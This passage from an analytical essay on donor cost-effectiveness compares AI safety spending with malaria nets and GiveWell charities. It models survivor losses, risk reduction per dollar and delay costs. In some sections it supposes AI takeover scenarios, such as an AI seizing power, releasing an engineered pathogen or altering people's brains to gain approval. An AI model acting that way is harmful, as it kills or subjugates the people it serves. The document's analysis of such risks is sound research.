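The time trade-off method could transfer to this case better than the existing weights. Researchers could ask people to choose between ten years in comfort under AI rule and a shorter time in a world that humans still run. Anyone who would give up two of the ten years to keep human rule has a d of 0.2. The answers would depend on how the researchers described AI rule, but they would at least be about losing control.

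### What people would give up for free elections

Political scientists have run experiments on something closer to losing control. In *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2026) surveyed people in eight countries, about 2,000 in most of them. Each person saw eight pairs of imaginary societies and chose one from each pair. The societies differed at random in features such as the respondent's own income, safety at night, public healthcare and whether the national government came from free elections. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much extra income would make up for losing free elections.

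The average American would give up free elections for extra income equal to twice the country's average, while the average respondent in urban China would do so for a quarter of their country's average. The paper's introduction gives somewhat higher figures for both. Free elections made respondents in China 8.9 percentage points more likely to choose a society, compared with 48.9 points in Argentina. The effect in China was smaller than that of 25 more days out of 100 on which people felt safe walking at night.

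Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, found that people in Brazil, France and the United States would want their income to roughly triple in exchange for giving up democracy. That figure is an extrapolation, because none of the imaginary societies offered a respondent even double the average income. *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?* reports that people in six countries, including Egypt and Thailand, consistently put a high priority on a safe country with free elections.

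To turn these prices into a d, the donor needs to know what extra income is worth compared with life itself. Suppose each doubling of income improves a year of life by a fraction g of that year's value. Then:

**d = g × log₂(1 + extra income needed / current income)**

For an American who earns the average income and would need extra income equal to twice that amount, the logarithm is 1.58. For a Chinese respondent who would need a quarter more income, it is 0.32. If g is 0.1, d is about 0.16 for the American and 0.03 for the Chinese respondent. If g is 0.4, d is about 0.63 and 0.13. Neither experiment measured g, so these values of g are only illustrative.

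A donor who counts everyone alive equally should use the world average of d, which could be well below a typical American's. In the 2026 study, country accounted for more than half of the explained differences in how much individuals valued elections, compared with about a quarter for income and safety. People in China may care less about elections because they have learned to live without them, or because they grew up with different ideas about authority. They may also have been careful about what they told a pollster.

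Losing free elections is also less drastic than permanent disempowerment, because countries can get them back and even an autocrat needs some cooperation from the public. This is a reason to set d higher than the experiments imply. But there are also reasons to set it lower, since an imagined loss may feel worse than the real one and survivors might get something in return for their lost influence. A d of about 0.2 seems reasonable for people who lose all political power but otherwise live much as they do now, and anything from near zero to 0.5 is defensible.

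### Fates worse than death

Death takes away the rest of a person's life. A captive can lose everything that makes those years worth living and also suffer throughout them, which is the best argument for a d above 1. An AI with advanced medicine could also keep someone alive and suffering for much longer than a natural lifespan. Rulers with capable machines would have little economic reason to keep slaves, but they could still do so out of cruelty.

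Health economists already work with states that people consider worse than death. The QALY scale sets being dead at zero, as *Drop Dead* (2020) explains, so any worse state needs a negative weight. In the usual version of time trade-off, respondents imagine ten years in full health followed by ten in the bad state, then say how many years of full health alone would be as good. If they answer five, the ten bad years cancel out five good ones, so the bad state's weight is −0.5.

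*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), based on interviews with 1,200 adults, gives the worst state on the questionnaire a weight of −0.567. For someone who would otherwise be in full health, d is about 1.57. In the study by Mukuria's group, 53% of participants rated the worst state as worse than being dead.

The method can't produce a weight below −1, which is a d of 2. A respondent who would rather die immediately than live through all twenty years gets −1, however terrible they think the state is, so *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets* treats that answer as "−1 or lower". It also found that some respondents repeatedly used zero as their lowest value, even for the worst state, apparently because they thought no state of health could be worse than death.

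People's views on this are also unstable. *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* (Moolla, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) questioned 220 Germans twice, two weeks apart. Individuals were very inconsistent about how the worst state compared with death, with an agreement score of 0.12, where 1 would be perfect, but the group's average values barely changed. A donor should therefore trust the average of many people's answers more than their own sense of how bad captivity would be.

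People who live in these states often disagree with the weights. *People in states worse than dead* (Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 6,611 Swedes aged 65 and over, 115 of whom were in states with negative weights on the older British scale. About 45% of those 115 called themselves happy or fairly happy, and fewer than 15% were very dissatisfied with their lives. They had probably adapted to their condition in ways that healthy people don't foresee. Survivors of an AI takeover might adapt too, which is a reason to lower d.

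Contentment is weaker evidence when the rulers can manufacture it. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a future in which people have plenty of engaging virtual worlds and pleasure-inducing drugs but can't afford some necessities. An AI could go further and alter people's brains to make them approve of it. Greenblatt's 51% already includes these people among the dead. But it also includes people changed in ways they would consider worse than death, and counting them as dead understates their loss.

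Even so, the average d is unlikely to exceed 1 unless terrible outcomes are common or extreme. If some survivors have a d of 0.2 and the rest are in the worst state on the British questionnaire, with a d of 1.57, about 58% would have to be in that worst state to bring the average to 1. If the worst fates had a d of 20 because they lasted for centuries, about 4% would be enough. Health surveys provide no evidence about such fates.

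### Survivors who end up better off

AI rule could make d negative by making people much richer. Suppose a takeover ends elections and triples everyone's income. By the 2026 figures from the election experiments, the average American would be about as well off as before, so d would be about zero. The average Chinese respondent would gain far more from the extra income than they would lose from the end of elections, and their d would be about −0.13 if g is 0.1.

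Longer lives could lower d much further. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) weighs the risks and benefits of advanced AI for people alive today, and supposes that success could raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. Its basic model gives life a positive quality both now and after success. The only other outcome is the death of everyone, so the model leaves out people who survive a failure. If AI rulers gave survivors the same 1,400 years at today's quality of life, d would be 1 − 1,400/40 = −34, and one survivor's gain would offset 34 deaths.

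That result depends on comparing the survivors with people today. But preventing a takeover might lead to a future where humans keep control of advanced AI and get the same medicine from it. Compared with people in that future, survivors of a takeover would gain nothing and lose their freedom. A large negative d makes sense only if people would go without most of AI's benefits unless it took over. A donor who believes that has a reason to doubt AI safety work, whatever the death toll.

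### From survivor loss to average loss

When 51% of people die, the average loss per person is m = 0.51 + 0.49 × d, where d is the loss to each survivor as a fraction of a death. The cost per life is the all-extinction cost multiplied by 1/m. The table also gives figures for a catastrophe that kills 10% of people.

| Survivor loss (d) | m if 51% die | Cost multiplier | m if 10% die | Cost multiplier |
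|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.41 | 2.4 | −0.08 | None (net loss) |
| 0 | 0.51 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 1.6 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 1.3 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.45 | 0.7 |

As long as d is between 0 and 1, the death share sets a limit on the correction. Survivors' losses can only add to the loss from deaths, so m is at least f, the death share. It can't be more than 1, because no survivor loses more than a life. Therefore:

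**1 ≤ 1/m ≤ 1/f**

If the death share is 51%, dropping the assumption that every AI catastrophe kills everyone at most roughly doubles the cost per life saved (1/0.51 = 1.96). At Levin's 89%, it adds at most 12%. These limits don't depend on how much self-rule is worth.

If about half of humanity dies, the choice of d matters fairly little. Raising d from 0 to 0.5 lowers the cost per life by about a third, while published estimates of the cost of reducing the risk differ by a factor of thousands. If 10% die, the same change divides the cost per life by 5.5. If nobody dies, m equals d, and the whole value of preventing the catastrophe depends on how bad life is for the survivors.

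The limit doesn't hold if d is negative. At a death share of 51%, m falls to zero when d is about −1.04, which means each survivor gains slightly more than each person who dies loses. If d is any lower, preventing the takeover would leave people alive today worse off on average. If only 10% die, m reaches zero when d is about −0.11.

A donor who starts from a probability of existential catastrophe also needs the average share of people killed across all such catastrophes, including those that kill nobody. If half were takeovers that killed 51% of people and half were gradual losses of influence that killed nobody, the average would be about 26% and the limit on the correction would rise to 3.9. If d were 0.2 for both kinds, m would be 0.40 and the cost per life would be about 2.5 times the all-extinction figure.

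## What a dollar of safety spending changes

Allowing for survivors might double or triple the cost per life saved. An error in the estimated risk reduction per dollar can change that cost far more, because published estimates of the cost of a one-in-a-million cut in risk range from $200,000 to $750 million. Nobody has measured any of these costs. Malaria researchers can give nets to some villages and not to others, then compare the deaths, but a similar trial of AI safety spending is impossible because there is no second world to compare with ours.

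### How people guess the effect

One method is to ask AI safety researchers how much risk another billion dollars would remove. They know the work best, but none has seen safety research avert an AI catastrophe, and many could benefit from the funding. The question also assumes that money can lower the risk. One forum writer complained that most analyses assume there is a way to cut the risk by 1% and people competent enough to do it, even though charity researchers have spent a decade trying to work out how much good deworming does.

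Another method assumes that each doubling of effort cuts the risk by a fixed percentage. Hazem's 5% per doubling comes from a comment on Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* (2022). Taylor had given researchers a 10% chance of averting a disaster that would otherwise happen, then divided it by the number of people in the field. The commenter objected that this gives the average person's contribution, which is higher than what one more person would add, because a field of 500 people should have much more than half the chance of a field of 1,000. The commenter suggested, without data, that each doubling of all the effort so far, adjusted for quality, might cut the risk by 5–10%.

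Call the relative cut per doubling r, the total spent so far S and the remaining risk p. Then:

**fall in risk per extra dollar ≈ k × p / S, where k = −log₂(1 − r)**

k is about 0.074 when r is 5% and about 0.152 when r is 10%. An extra dollar reduces the risk by more when the risk is high and by less when the field has already spent a lot.

A third method uses logarithmic returns, where each doubling removes the same number of percentage points. One set of forum models works this way and counts the results in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, in absolute terms. The writer assumed that a field of 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. For a field of n people, this formula reproduces the published result:

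**risk removed = 0.20 × ln(n) / ln(100,000)**

If the field has 350 people, as the writer estimates, one more career averts 49 microdooms. The formula also implies that those 350 people had already removed about 10 percentage points of risk, more than half of what 100,000 people could remove. That is hard to believe, and it results from the curve being steepest at the start.

The writer tried two other models. The first assumes that growth from 350 to 10,000 people lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, with each added person contributing equally, so each career averts 10 microdooms. The second assumes that the existing 350 people are already lowering the risk by 10 points and that a tenth of them do 90% of the good. The average is then 286 microdooms per person, but the median person averts only 31. The 286 is an average contribution, so it has the flaw Taylor's commenter pointed out.

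All of these models assume that AI risk is above 20%, and the 10 or 20 percentage points of risk that safety work removes are the writer's own assumption. Halving that reduction halves every result. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in 2011 that estimates built from rough guesses need a large adjustment towards what charities usually achieve, and that people who think they are being conservative rarely adjust enough. His argument applies especially strongly here because every input is a guess.

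### The field in 2026

The field has grown a lot since most of these estimates were made. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 1,100 full-time equivalents (600 of them technical), up from about 400 in 2022. Readers thought this was too low because it leaves out many academics and others who work on safety outside safety organisations. At 1,100 people, the logarithmic model gives 16 microdooms per career, a third of the original 49.

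Money has grown faster than staff. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training people for the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). The funders listed by the grants platform Manifund in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $570 million in total in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These sums count some money twice, when one funder gives through another, and leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

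Adding what the larger funders gave before 2025 brings total spending so far to roughly $3 billion. Denkenberger's group estimated the value of an extra dollar when total spending is $3 billion, so their estimate roughly fits today's level. At the end of 2025 the total was closer to $1.2 billion. If returns depend on the total, the value of the next dollar fell by about 60% during 2026.

More money doesn't mean proportionally more research. The number of technical staff has been growing by about 21% a year, while these funders' giving more than tripled in one year. Some of the extra money pays for computing power and higher salaries, and some is for later years. If 10% more money buys only 5% more useful work, the cost per life saved is twice what the formula gives.

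Funders also have too few people to decide where the money should go. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal, says a new grantmaker would probably move over $30 million in the first year, and that without that person the money would usually sit in an account. A small donor who supports an organisation that Coefficient Giving would have funded anyway may therefore only add to the unspent money. A donor who finds a good project that the large funders haven't had time to assess could do much better than the formula suggests.

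Returns might also fall more slowly than the formula implies. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the AI systems that matter instead of weaker ones. The doubling rule applies to quality-adjusted effort, so a year's work on those systems could count as several years of earlier work.

### A field ten times larger

If the field has spent $3 billion so far, the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and each doubling of spending cuts that risk by 5%, then the next dollar lowers the risk by 0.074 × 0.10 / $3 billion, or about 2.5 in a trillion. To isolate the effect of the field's size, we assume that a catastrophe kills all 8 billion people. The next dollar then saves lives at a cost of $51 each.

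If total spending grew to $30 billion, the risk would fall to about 8.4%. Saving one more life would then cost about $600, nearly twelve times the earlier cost. A factor of ten comes from the larger total, and the rest from having less risk left to remove. Under strictly logarithmic returns, the cost would rise exactly tenfold.

| | $3 billion spent | $30 billion spent |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining risk, starting from 10% | 10% | 8.4% |
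| Price of a one-in-a-million cut | $405,000 | $4.8 million |
| Cost per life | $51 | $600 |
| Cost per life, starting from a 0.38% risk | $1,330 | $15,800 |

The bottom row uses the superforecasters' estimate of AI extinction risk. At that risk, a field ten times larger raises the cost of saving a life through AI safety from well below the $5,500 for nets to nearly three times that amount. At a 10% risk, AI safety saves a life for far less than nets do at either field size.

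The average cost per life is the relevant figure for a funder deciding whether to pay for the whole expansion. The extra $27 billion would save about 125 million lives, or one for every $215 on average, though the first billion would save many more lives than the last.

The $51 cost per life looks very low because a 5% cut in risk is a large return on $3 billion. No evidence rules out that doubling spending would cut the risk by only 0.5%, or not at all. With a 0.5% cut, saving the next life would cost about $520 at a 10% risk and $13,600 at the superforecasters' risk.

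### Work that changes some outcomes more than others

All of these methods produce one number for the fall in risk. When spending doesn't cut every outcome in the same proportion, each outcome needs its own change in probability:

**lives saved = N × (Δp₁ × loss₁ + Δp₂ × loss₂ + …)**

Here Δp is positive for an outcome that becomes less likely and negative for one that becomes more likely.

Greenblatt estimates that a quarter of takeovers kill everyone and that the rest kill 35% of people on average. With a survivor loss of 0.2, takeovers that leave survivors have a loss of 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.48, and the average loss over all takeovers is 0.61. A $1 billion programme that prevents 0.01 percentage points of takeover risk, spread evenly across all takeovers, therefore saves 488,000 lives at about $2,050 each.

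Biosecurity can save lives without preventing any takeovers. An AI seizing power might release an engineered pathogen, and early detection and good protective equipment would keep more people alive even if the AI won. Suppose $1 billion of this work lowers the death share from 35% to 10% in takeovers that account for 0.01 percentage points of risk. The average loss per person in those takeovers falls from 0.48 of a life to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.28. That saves 160,000 lives at $6,250 each.

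The same defences would work against pandemics that people start with AI's help. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* attributes about half of its 12% estimate of existential risk from AI to catastrophes in which humans never lose control of it, and recommends that funders do more about AI-assisted pandemics and nuclear war. If the biosecurity programme also prevented 0.01 percentage points of risk from a recoverable pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, it would save another 80,000 lives. The cost per life would fall to about $4,170, which is less than for bed nets. Coefficient Giving has committed more than $150 million to biosecurity so far in 2026, and a calculation based on takeover risk alone would assign that spending no benefit.

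Other safety work might prevent extinction even if humans lose control. Researchers could try to give AI systems at least a slight concern for human life that would last even if the rest of their training failed. Suppose $1 billion of this work shifts 0.01 percentage points of probability from extinction to a takeover that kills 35% of people. The loss in those cases falls from 1 to 0.48, which saves an expected 416,000 lives at about $2,400 each.

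| What $1 billion does to 0.01 percentage points of risk | Change in takeover risk | Loss before | Loss after | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents takeovers of every kind | Falls | 0.61 | 0 | 488,000 | $2,050 |
| Lowers the death share from 35% to 10% | None | 0.48 | 0.28 | 160,000 | $6,250 |
| Turns extinction into survival under AI rule | None | 1 | 0.48 | 416,000 | $2,400 |

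For people alive today, keeping an AI from killing everyone after it takes over is worth nearly as much as preventing a typical takeover. This depends on how the AI treats the survivors. If their lives were so bad that d was 1.5, the loss after the change would be 1.33, and the same work would do as much harm as killing 260,000 people.

### Projects that do nothing or do harm

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, published a model in 2023 that handles several of these complications. It compares spending on global health, animal welfare and existential risk in years of healthy life per $1,000. It calculates the effect on near-term catastrophes separately from the effect on extinction, so it can count the benefit of preventing a disaster that most people would survive. Users enter a range for each input, and the software draws 150,000 random combinations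 and calculates a result for each.

In each simulated case, a project can succeed, achieve nothing or make things worse. The default settings for a very large AI safety project, costing at least $8 billion, are:

- a 97.3% chance of no effect;
- a 70% chance that any effect is good, and a 30% chance that it is harmful;
- harm that is 30% as large as the benefit of success.

One reader thought that $8 billion should buy better odds than these. The modellers replied that the extra money makes no difference if the technical problem is too hard to solve, or so easy that someone will solve it anyway. Even if the problem falls between those extremes, companies and governments would still have to adopt the solution. This is a good argument for a high chance of failure, but it gives little reason to choose 97% over 80%.

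Let g be the chance that an effect is good and h the size of the harm relative to a success. The expected effect is then:

**chance of any effect × [g − (1 − g) × h] × size of a success**

With the defaults, this is 0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3), or about 1.6% of a success. Most of the reduction comes from the high chance that the project has no effect. The possibility of backfiring raises the cost per life by only 15% compared with a project that has the same 70% chance of a good effect but can't do harm.

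The possibility that spending does harm matters much more under harsher assumptions. A companion analysis tests a dozen invented projects, and in more than half of them, any effect the project has is 45% likely to be harmful. For some of these, the harm can be anywhere from a tenth as large as the benefit of a success to just as large.

| Chance that an effect is good (g) | Size of harm (h) | Cost per life, compared with no harm |
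|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.3 | 1.15 times |
| 70% | 1 | 1.75 times |
| 55% | 0.55 | 1.8 times |
| 55% | 1 | 5.5 times |
| 50% | 1 | No net benefit |

Multiplying the estimates in the earlier tables by 1.6% would usually count failures twice, because a guess that $1 billion cuts the risk by 1% is usually an average that already allows for projects that achieve nothing. The guess may well leave out harm, though, so the multipliers in the table can apply.

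Commenters on Taylor's post argue that safety work could raise the risk in several ways. It could reassure governments and companies when they ought to be worried. Warnings about powerful AI may have helped inspire the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. Researchers gain status by publishing, even when their results help others build more dangerous systems. A reader of Hazem's calculator added that past safety research had made AI easier to sell, and advised anyone entering the field to work out how to avoid doing the same before adjusting any inputs. Working that out seems more useful than arguing over whether g is 70% or 60%.

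Rethink Priorities warns against using the model for definitive comparisons. When the simulations allow for a long future, the average swings between positive and negative from one run to the next and takes billions of samples to stabilize. Much of that swing comes from uncertainty about how many people will live in the future, so it should matter less to this donor. The software also draws each input independently, which is a more relevant weakness. If the most influential projects are also the most likely to backfire, the resulting average is too optimistic.

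### The lives lost by waiting

Safety work that slows AI down could also cost lives in a more direct way. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Some 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that a superintelligence that went well would cure disease and ageing. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it immediately gives people more years on average than never building it as long as:

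**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average remaining life, x would have to be below 33%.

The more realistic choice is between building advanced AI now and building it later, when it might be safer. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. At a starting risk of 50% it is more than nine years, and at 5% there should be no delay. Discounting future years favours waiting, because most of the extra life AI might provide is far off. With a 3% annual discount, the best delay at a 20% starting risk rises to 2.6 years.

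For short delays, the model overstates the deaths. It gives everyone a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which for 8.3 billion people is more than 200 million deaths. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year. At that lower rate, and with the risk still falling by a tenth each year, waiting another year saves more life than it loses whenever the risk is above about 6%. With the model's 1-in-40 chance, the threshold is about 19%. The gap narrows for longer delays, because the people now alive get older and die at a higher rate.

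The argument applies to spending that delays AI, such as campaigns for a pause. Jaan Tallinn, a large donor whose priorities appear in Manifund's bulletin, wants speed limits on AI and committees that can veto it. The argument doesn't apply to research that makes AI safer without delaying it, and that research becomes more valuable if each survivor can expect to live for centuries. Malaria nets also become more valuable, because a child they save could live to receive the same life-extending treatment.

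Bostrom thinks developers should often reach the required capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, because he expects safety research to go fastest during that pause. At a starting risk of 20%, the recommended pause in his scenarios for this stage is up to about 16 months. Spending to prepare for such a pause, for example on better tests, fits his argument. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

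Suppose a $1 billion campaign has a 1% chance of delaying superintelligence by a year, and that a year of extra research would lower the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. If every catastrophe killed everyone, the lower risk would save an expected 800,000 lives, at $1,250 each. But 62 million people would die during that year, and on Bostrom's assumptions an on-time launch would have saved 90% of them. A 1% chance of losing those lives is an expected loss of about 560,000. The campaign would therefore save about 240,000 lives on net, at roughly $4,100 each.

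If some takeovers leave survivors, the campaign can lose more lives than it saves. With an average loss of 0.61, the lower risk saves only 488,000 lives, fewer than are lost to the delay. But this assumes that an AI in power would give its subjects the same life-extending medicine. If it didn't, they would live for 40 more years instead of 1,400, so d would be about 0.97. The average loss would then be close to 1, and the campaign would again save more lives than it loses. The net result also improves if the new medicine takes years to reach most people, because an on-time launch would then have saved fewer of those who die during the delay.

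In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom criticizes Bostrom's paper for leaving out future generations. A donor who has already decided to leave them out has no reason to be moved by that objection, but Haggstrom also makes a point about preferences that applies to this donor. He thinks that if you asked people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, most would find the question absurd and reject even 1%. He cites no survey, but his claim is about what living people want. The previous section used people's own choices to put a value on political control, and a donor who relies on those choices to set d can't easily ignore people's preferences here.

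Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. A count of expected lives doesn't account for consent, so a donor who accepts this objection might fund a campaign for a pause even if it saved no lives on balance.

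## What it costs to save a life through global health

The figure of $5,500 per life saved by malaria nets is based on trials and counts of deaths, but a donor can't compare it directly with the cost of preventing an AI catastrophe. The people saved differ in age, and an AI catastrophe could also kill the children the nets had saved.

### The four top charities

GiveWell publishes an average cost per life for each of its four top charities, calculated from its grants in 2022–2024.

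| Programme | Charity | Cost of delivery | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | Helen Keller Intl | $2 per child per year | $3,500 |
| Malaria medicine | Malaria Consortium | $7 per child per season | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for infant vaccines | New Incentives | $146 per infant vaccinated | $4,500 |
| Malaria nets | Against Malaria Foundation | $6 per net | $5,500 |

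Nets are the most expensive of the four, so using them as the benchmark slightly favours AI safety. Donors can't count on the other three being cheaper, though, because costs vary a lot by place. GiveWell (2021, updated 2025) estimates that malaria medicine funded by two March 2024 grants cost about $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo. It also warns that the charity with the lowest average cost isn't necessarily the best place for the next donation.

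GiveWell expects the cost of saving a life to rise because it fills the cheapest funding gaps first. So far the published averages have barely changed. For 2021–2023, malaria medicine cost $4,500 per life saved, and the other three programmes cost the same as they do now.

### How $3,000 saves one life

It may seem odd that a $7 treatment costs thousands of dollars per life saved. To explain the difference, GiveWell (2024) works through a $6.4 million grant for malaria medicine in Nigeria, one of its cheaper grants. Small children take a course of the medicine each month during the rainy part of the year, when malaria spreads fastest. Here is what $3,000 buys:

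1. A monthly course costs $1.37 to deliver, so the money pays for 2,189 courses.
2. A season takes 4.4 courses on average, which is enough for 498 children under five.
3. Without the medicine, 4.1 children in this population would die of malaria in a year. This includes some older children who don't get the medicine but catch less malaria when the younger ones are protected.
4. About 70% of those deaths, or 2.9, would happen during the season.
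5. Trials suggest that the medicine prevents 46% of them, or 1.3 deaths.
6. Some other funders will respond to the grant by moving their money elsewhere, which reduces the total to 1.0.

Without the last step, which adjusts for a donor's money displacing other funding, the cost would be about $2,300 per life. Most AI safety estimates don't make this adjustment, although donations can displace other funding there too. Hazem's calculator does, using a 30% chance that the student's work would not have happened otherwise.

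Any of these steps could be wrong. The forum post *Concerns about AMF from GiveWell reading* argues that GiveWell's 2021 model is uncertain enough that nets could cost $20,000 or more per life saved. A programme may also save the same frail children year after year and count each rescue as a new life. GiveWell guesses in *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* that this overstates the lives saved by about 10%, which would raise the cost for nets to about $6,050. Even $20,000 is less than four times the published figure, whereas the AI safety estimates differ by a factor of thousands.

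The calculation also leaves out benefits other than preventing deaths. GiveWell thinks that children who avoid malaria earn more as adults, and these higher earnings make up 20% to 35% of the medicine's modelled benefit in Nigeria. A donor who counts the losses of people who survive an AI takeover should count these earnings too. If the same shares hold elsewhere, the average cost of malaria medicine falls from $4,000 per life to between $2,600 and $3,200.

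### Aid cuts and a lower bar

In early 2025, cuts to foreign aid halted many health projects and left funding for others uncertain. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* counts 25 grants, worth $53 million, that responded directly to the cuts, and more than half of that money went to malaria prevention. In the same year, the top charities' share of the money GiveWell directed fell from 76% to 29%. GiveWell attributes the fall to the charities' funding needs that year, not to a lower opinion of their programmes.

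The averages for 2022–2024 can't show how the cuts changed the cost per life saved. That cost could have fallen, because a grant displaces less money when other funders have already left, and because more children die where treatment is hard to get. It could also have risen, because a charity that relied on aid-funded clinics or staff may now have to pay for them itself.

A larger change came in July 2026, when Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). GiveWell expects to grant about $1 billion in total in 2026, more than twice the $427 million it directed in 2025.

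To spend that much, GiveWell has to accept less cost-effective grants. In 2025 it generally required a grant to do at least 8 times as much good per dollar as the fixed benchmark it rates programmes against, and the average grant did 16 times as much. In 2026 it lowered the minimum to 6 times, and Coefficient Giving warns that extra money will achieve less than it did in the past couple of years.

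GiveWell expects the $427 million from 2025 to save about 86,000 lives, or one for every $5,000. If $5,000 per life corresponds to the average rating of 16, a grant that only just meets the new minimum saves a life for about $13,000. This is a rough figure, because some of the money went to programmes with other aims.

The AI safety estimates in the previous section are for the next dollar, so the fairest comparison is with the next dollar given to GiveWell. Saving a life with that additional money probably costs more than $5,500 and may cost up to $13,000. The value of an extra dollar has therefore fallen for both AI safety and GiveWell during 2026.

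### A child's life and an average life

*Concerns about AMF from GiveWell reading* reports that about 80% of the deaths that malaria nets prevent are of children under five. An AI catastrophe would kill people of every age, so counting deaths rather than years of life lost favours AI safety.

Hazem assumes that a child saved at the age of two gains 58 years, so at $5,500 per life, nets cost about $95 per year of life. Lewis's average of 32.5 remaining years for everyone alive is probably too low. It subtracts people's average age from life expectancy at birth, but someone who has already reached 38 can expect to live past that life expectancy. Bostrom's 40 years is more plausible. If the catastrophe is ten years away, though, a person with 40 years left loses only 30 of them.

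A donor can allow for age by adjusting the benchmark:

**adjusted benchmark = cost per life for nets × value of an average life / value of a life saved by nets**

If we value a life by the years it has left, the benchmark falls from $5,500 to about $3,800 for a catastrophe now and $2,800 for one ten years from now. These figures assume that everyone saved by nets is two years old, so the correction is slightly too large.

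GiveWell doesn't value lives simply by the years left. It uses moral weights, which are points for different kinds of benefit, and doubling one very poor person's spending for a year is worth 1 point. GiveWell (2025) gives these weights for preventing a death:

| Age at death | Weight |
|---|---|
| Newborn | 84 |
| 1–4 | 127 |
| 5–9 | 134 |
| 40 | 86 |
| Over 80 | 12 |

For malaria, GiveWell assigns an average of 116 points to preventing a death under age five and 73 to preventing a later one. Preventing deaths therefore dominates its comparisons. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* (2025) estimates that $10,000 can either double the spending of about 15 very poor people for a year or prevent two children from dying of malaria. Preventing the two deaths is worth about 15 times as many points.

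Because four fifths of the deaths that nets prevent are of children under five, a life saved by nets counts for about 107 points on average in GiveWell's weights. If an average victim of an AI catastrophe is given the weight for age 40, which is 86, the benchmark falls to $4,400. It falls less than it does with life-years because GiveWell gives young children less weight than their remaining years would imply.

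The weights have changed a lot. In early 2019, GiveWell relied on its staff's values, which put a child's life at 48 points and an adult's at 85. It then paid for a survey of about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya, who valued young children more than adults. The current age pattern combines the answers of about 70 large donors (weighted 60%), years of life lost (30%) and one staff member's views (10%). GiveWell calls this approach unsatisfactory.

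| How the donor values a death | Life saved by nets | Average life | Adjusted benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every life counts equally | 1 | 1 | $5,500 |
| Years left, catastrophe now | 58 | 40 | $3,800 |
| Years left, Lewis's average | 58 | 32.5 | $3,100 |
| Years left, catastrophe in ten years | 58 | 30 | $2,800 |
| GiveWell's current weights | 107 | 86 | $4,400 |
| GiveWell staff's weights, early 2019 | 55 | 85 | $8,400 |

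Under the 2019 staff weights, correcting for the age of the people saved makes nets look worse instead of better. Most people would probably agree with the survey respondents rather than the staff, but on some reasonable views age counts against nets.

### What advanced AI does to the value of nets

Two possible outcomes of AI reduce the value of global health donations. A child saved from malaria could die in an AI catastrophe a few years later, in which case the donation would have given the child only those years. Or AI could end malaria, in which case a later donation would go toward protecting a child who would have survived anyway.

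Hazem includes both, with three scenarios:

- **AI goes well (28.5%).** It soon ends most poverty and disease, so the donation keeps only 10% of its value.
- **AI causes a catastrophe (0.2%).** The child dies two years later, so the donation keeps about 3%.
- **Advanced AI hasn't arrived (71.3%).** The donation keeps its full value.

The average is about 74%, which raises the cost per life from $4,000 to about $5,400.

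Nearly all of this adjustment comes from the first scenario. If half of the children survived the catastrophe unharmed, the cost would fall by only about $7. Survival affects the cost more at the 25% risk that Hazem should have attributed to Samotsvety, which raises the chance of catastrophe in the calculation to about 7%. The cost is then about $5,430 if everyone dies, and about $5,240 if the average loss is 0.61, the figure from Greenblatt's death tolls and a survivor loss of 0.2.

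The first scenario hardly applies to a donation made today. Hazem's figures are for someone who starts work in 2029, and the 74% corresponds to a donation in the middle of that career, around 2031. AI might already be ending malaria by then, but an AI that arrives in 2031 can't save a child who would die in the next rainy season. For a donor giving now, the prospect of successful AI is more a reason to give soon than a reason to lower the estimated value of nets. Coefficient Giving also cites the chance that AI will reduce the need for global health funding as one reason to spend faster.

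For a donation made now, that leaves the chance that the child later dies or suffers in a catastrophe. Let p be the probability of catastrophe, m the average loss and k the share of the child's remaining years that pass before it happens. Then:

**adjusted cost per life = cost per life for nets / (1 − p × m × (1 − k))**

The table uses $5,500 for nets and a catastrophe in ten years, so k is 10/58.

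| Probability of catastrophe | Everyone dies (m = 1) | m = 0.61 | m = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5,550 | $5,530 | $5,510 |
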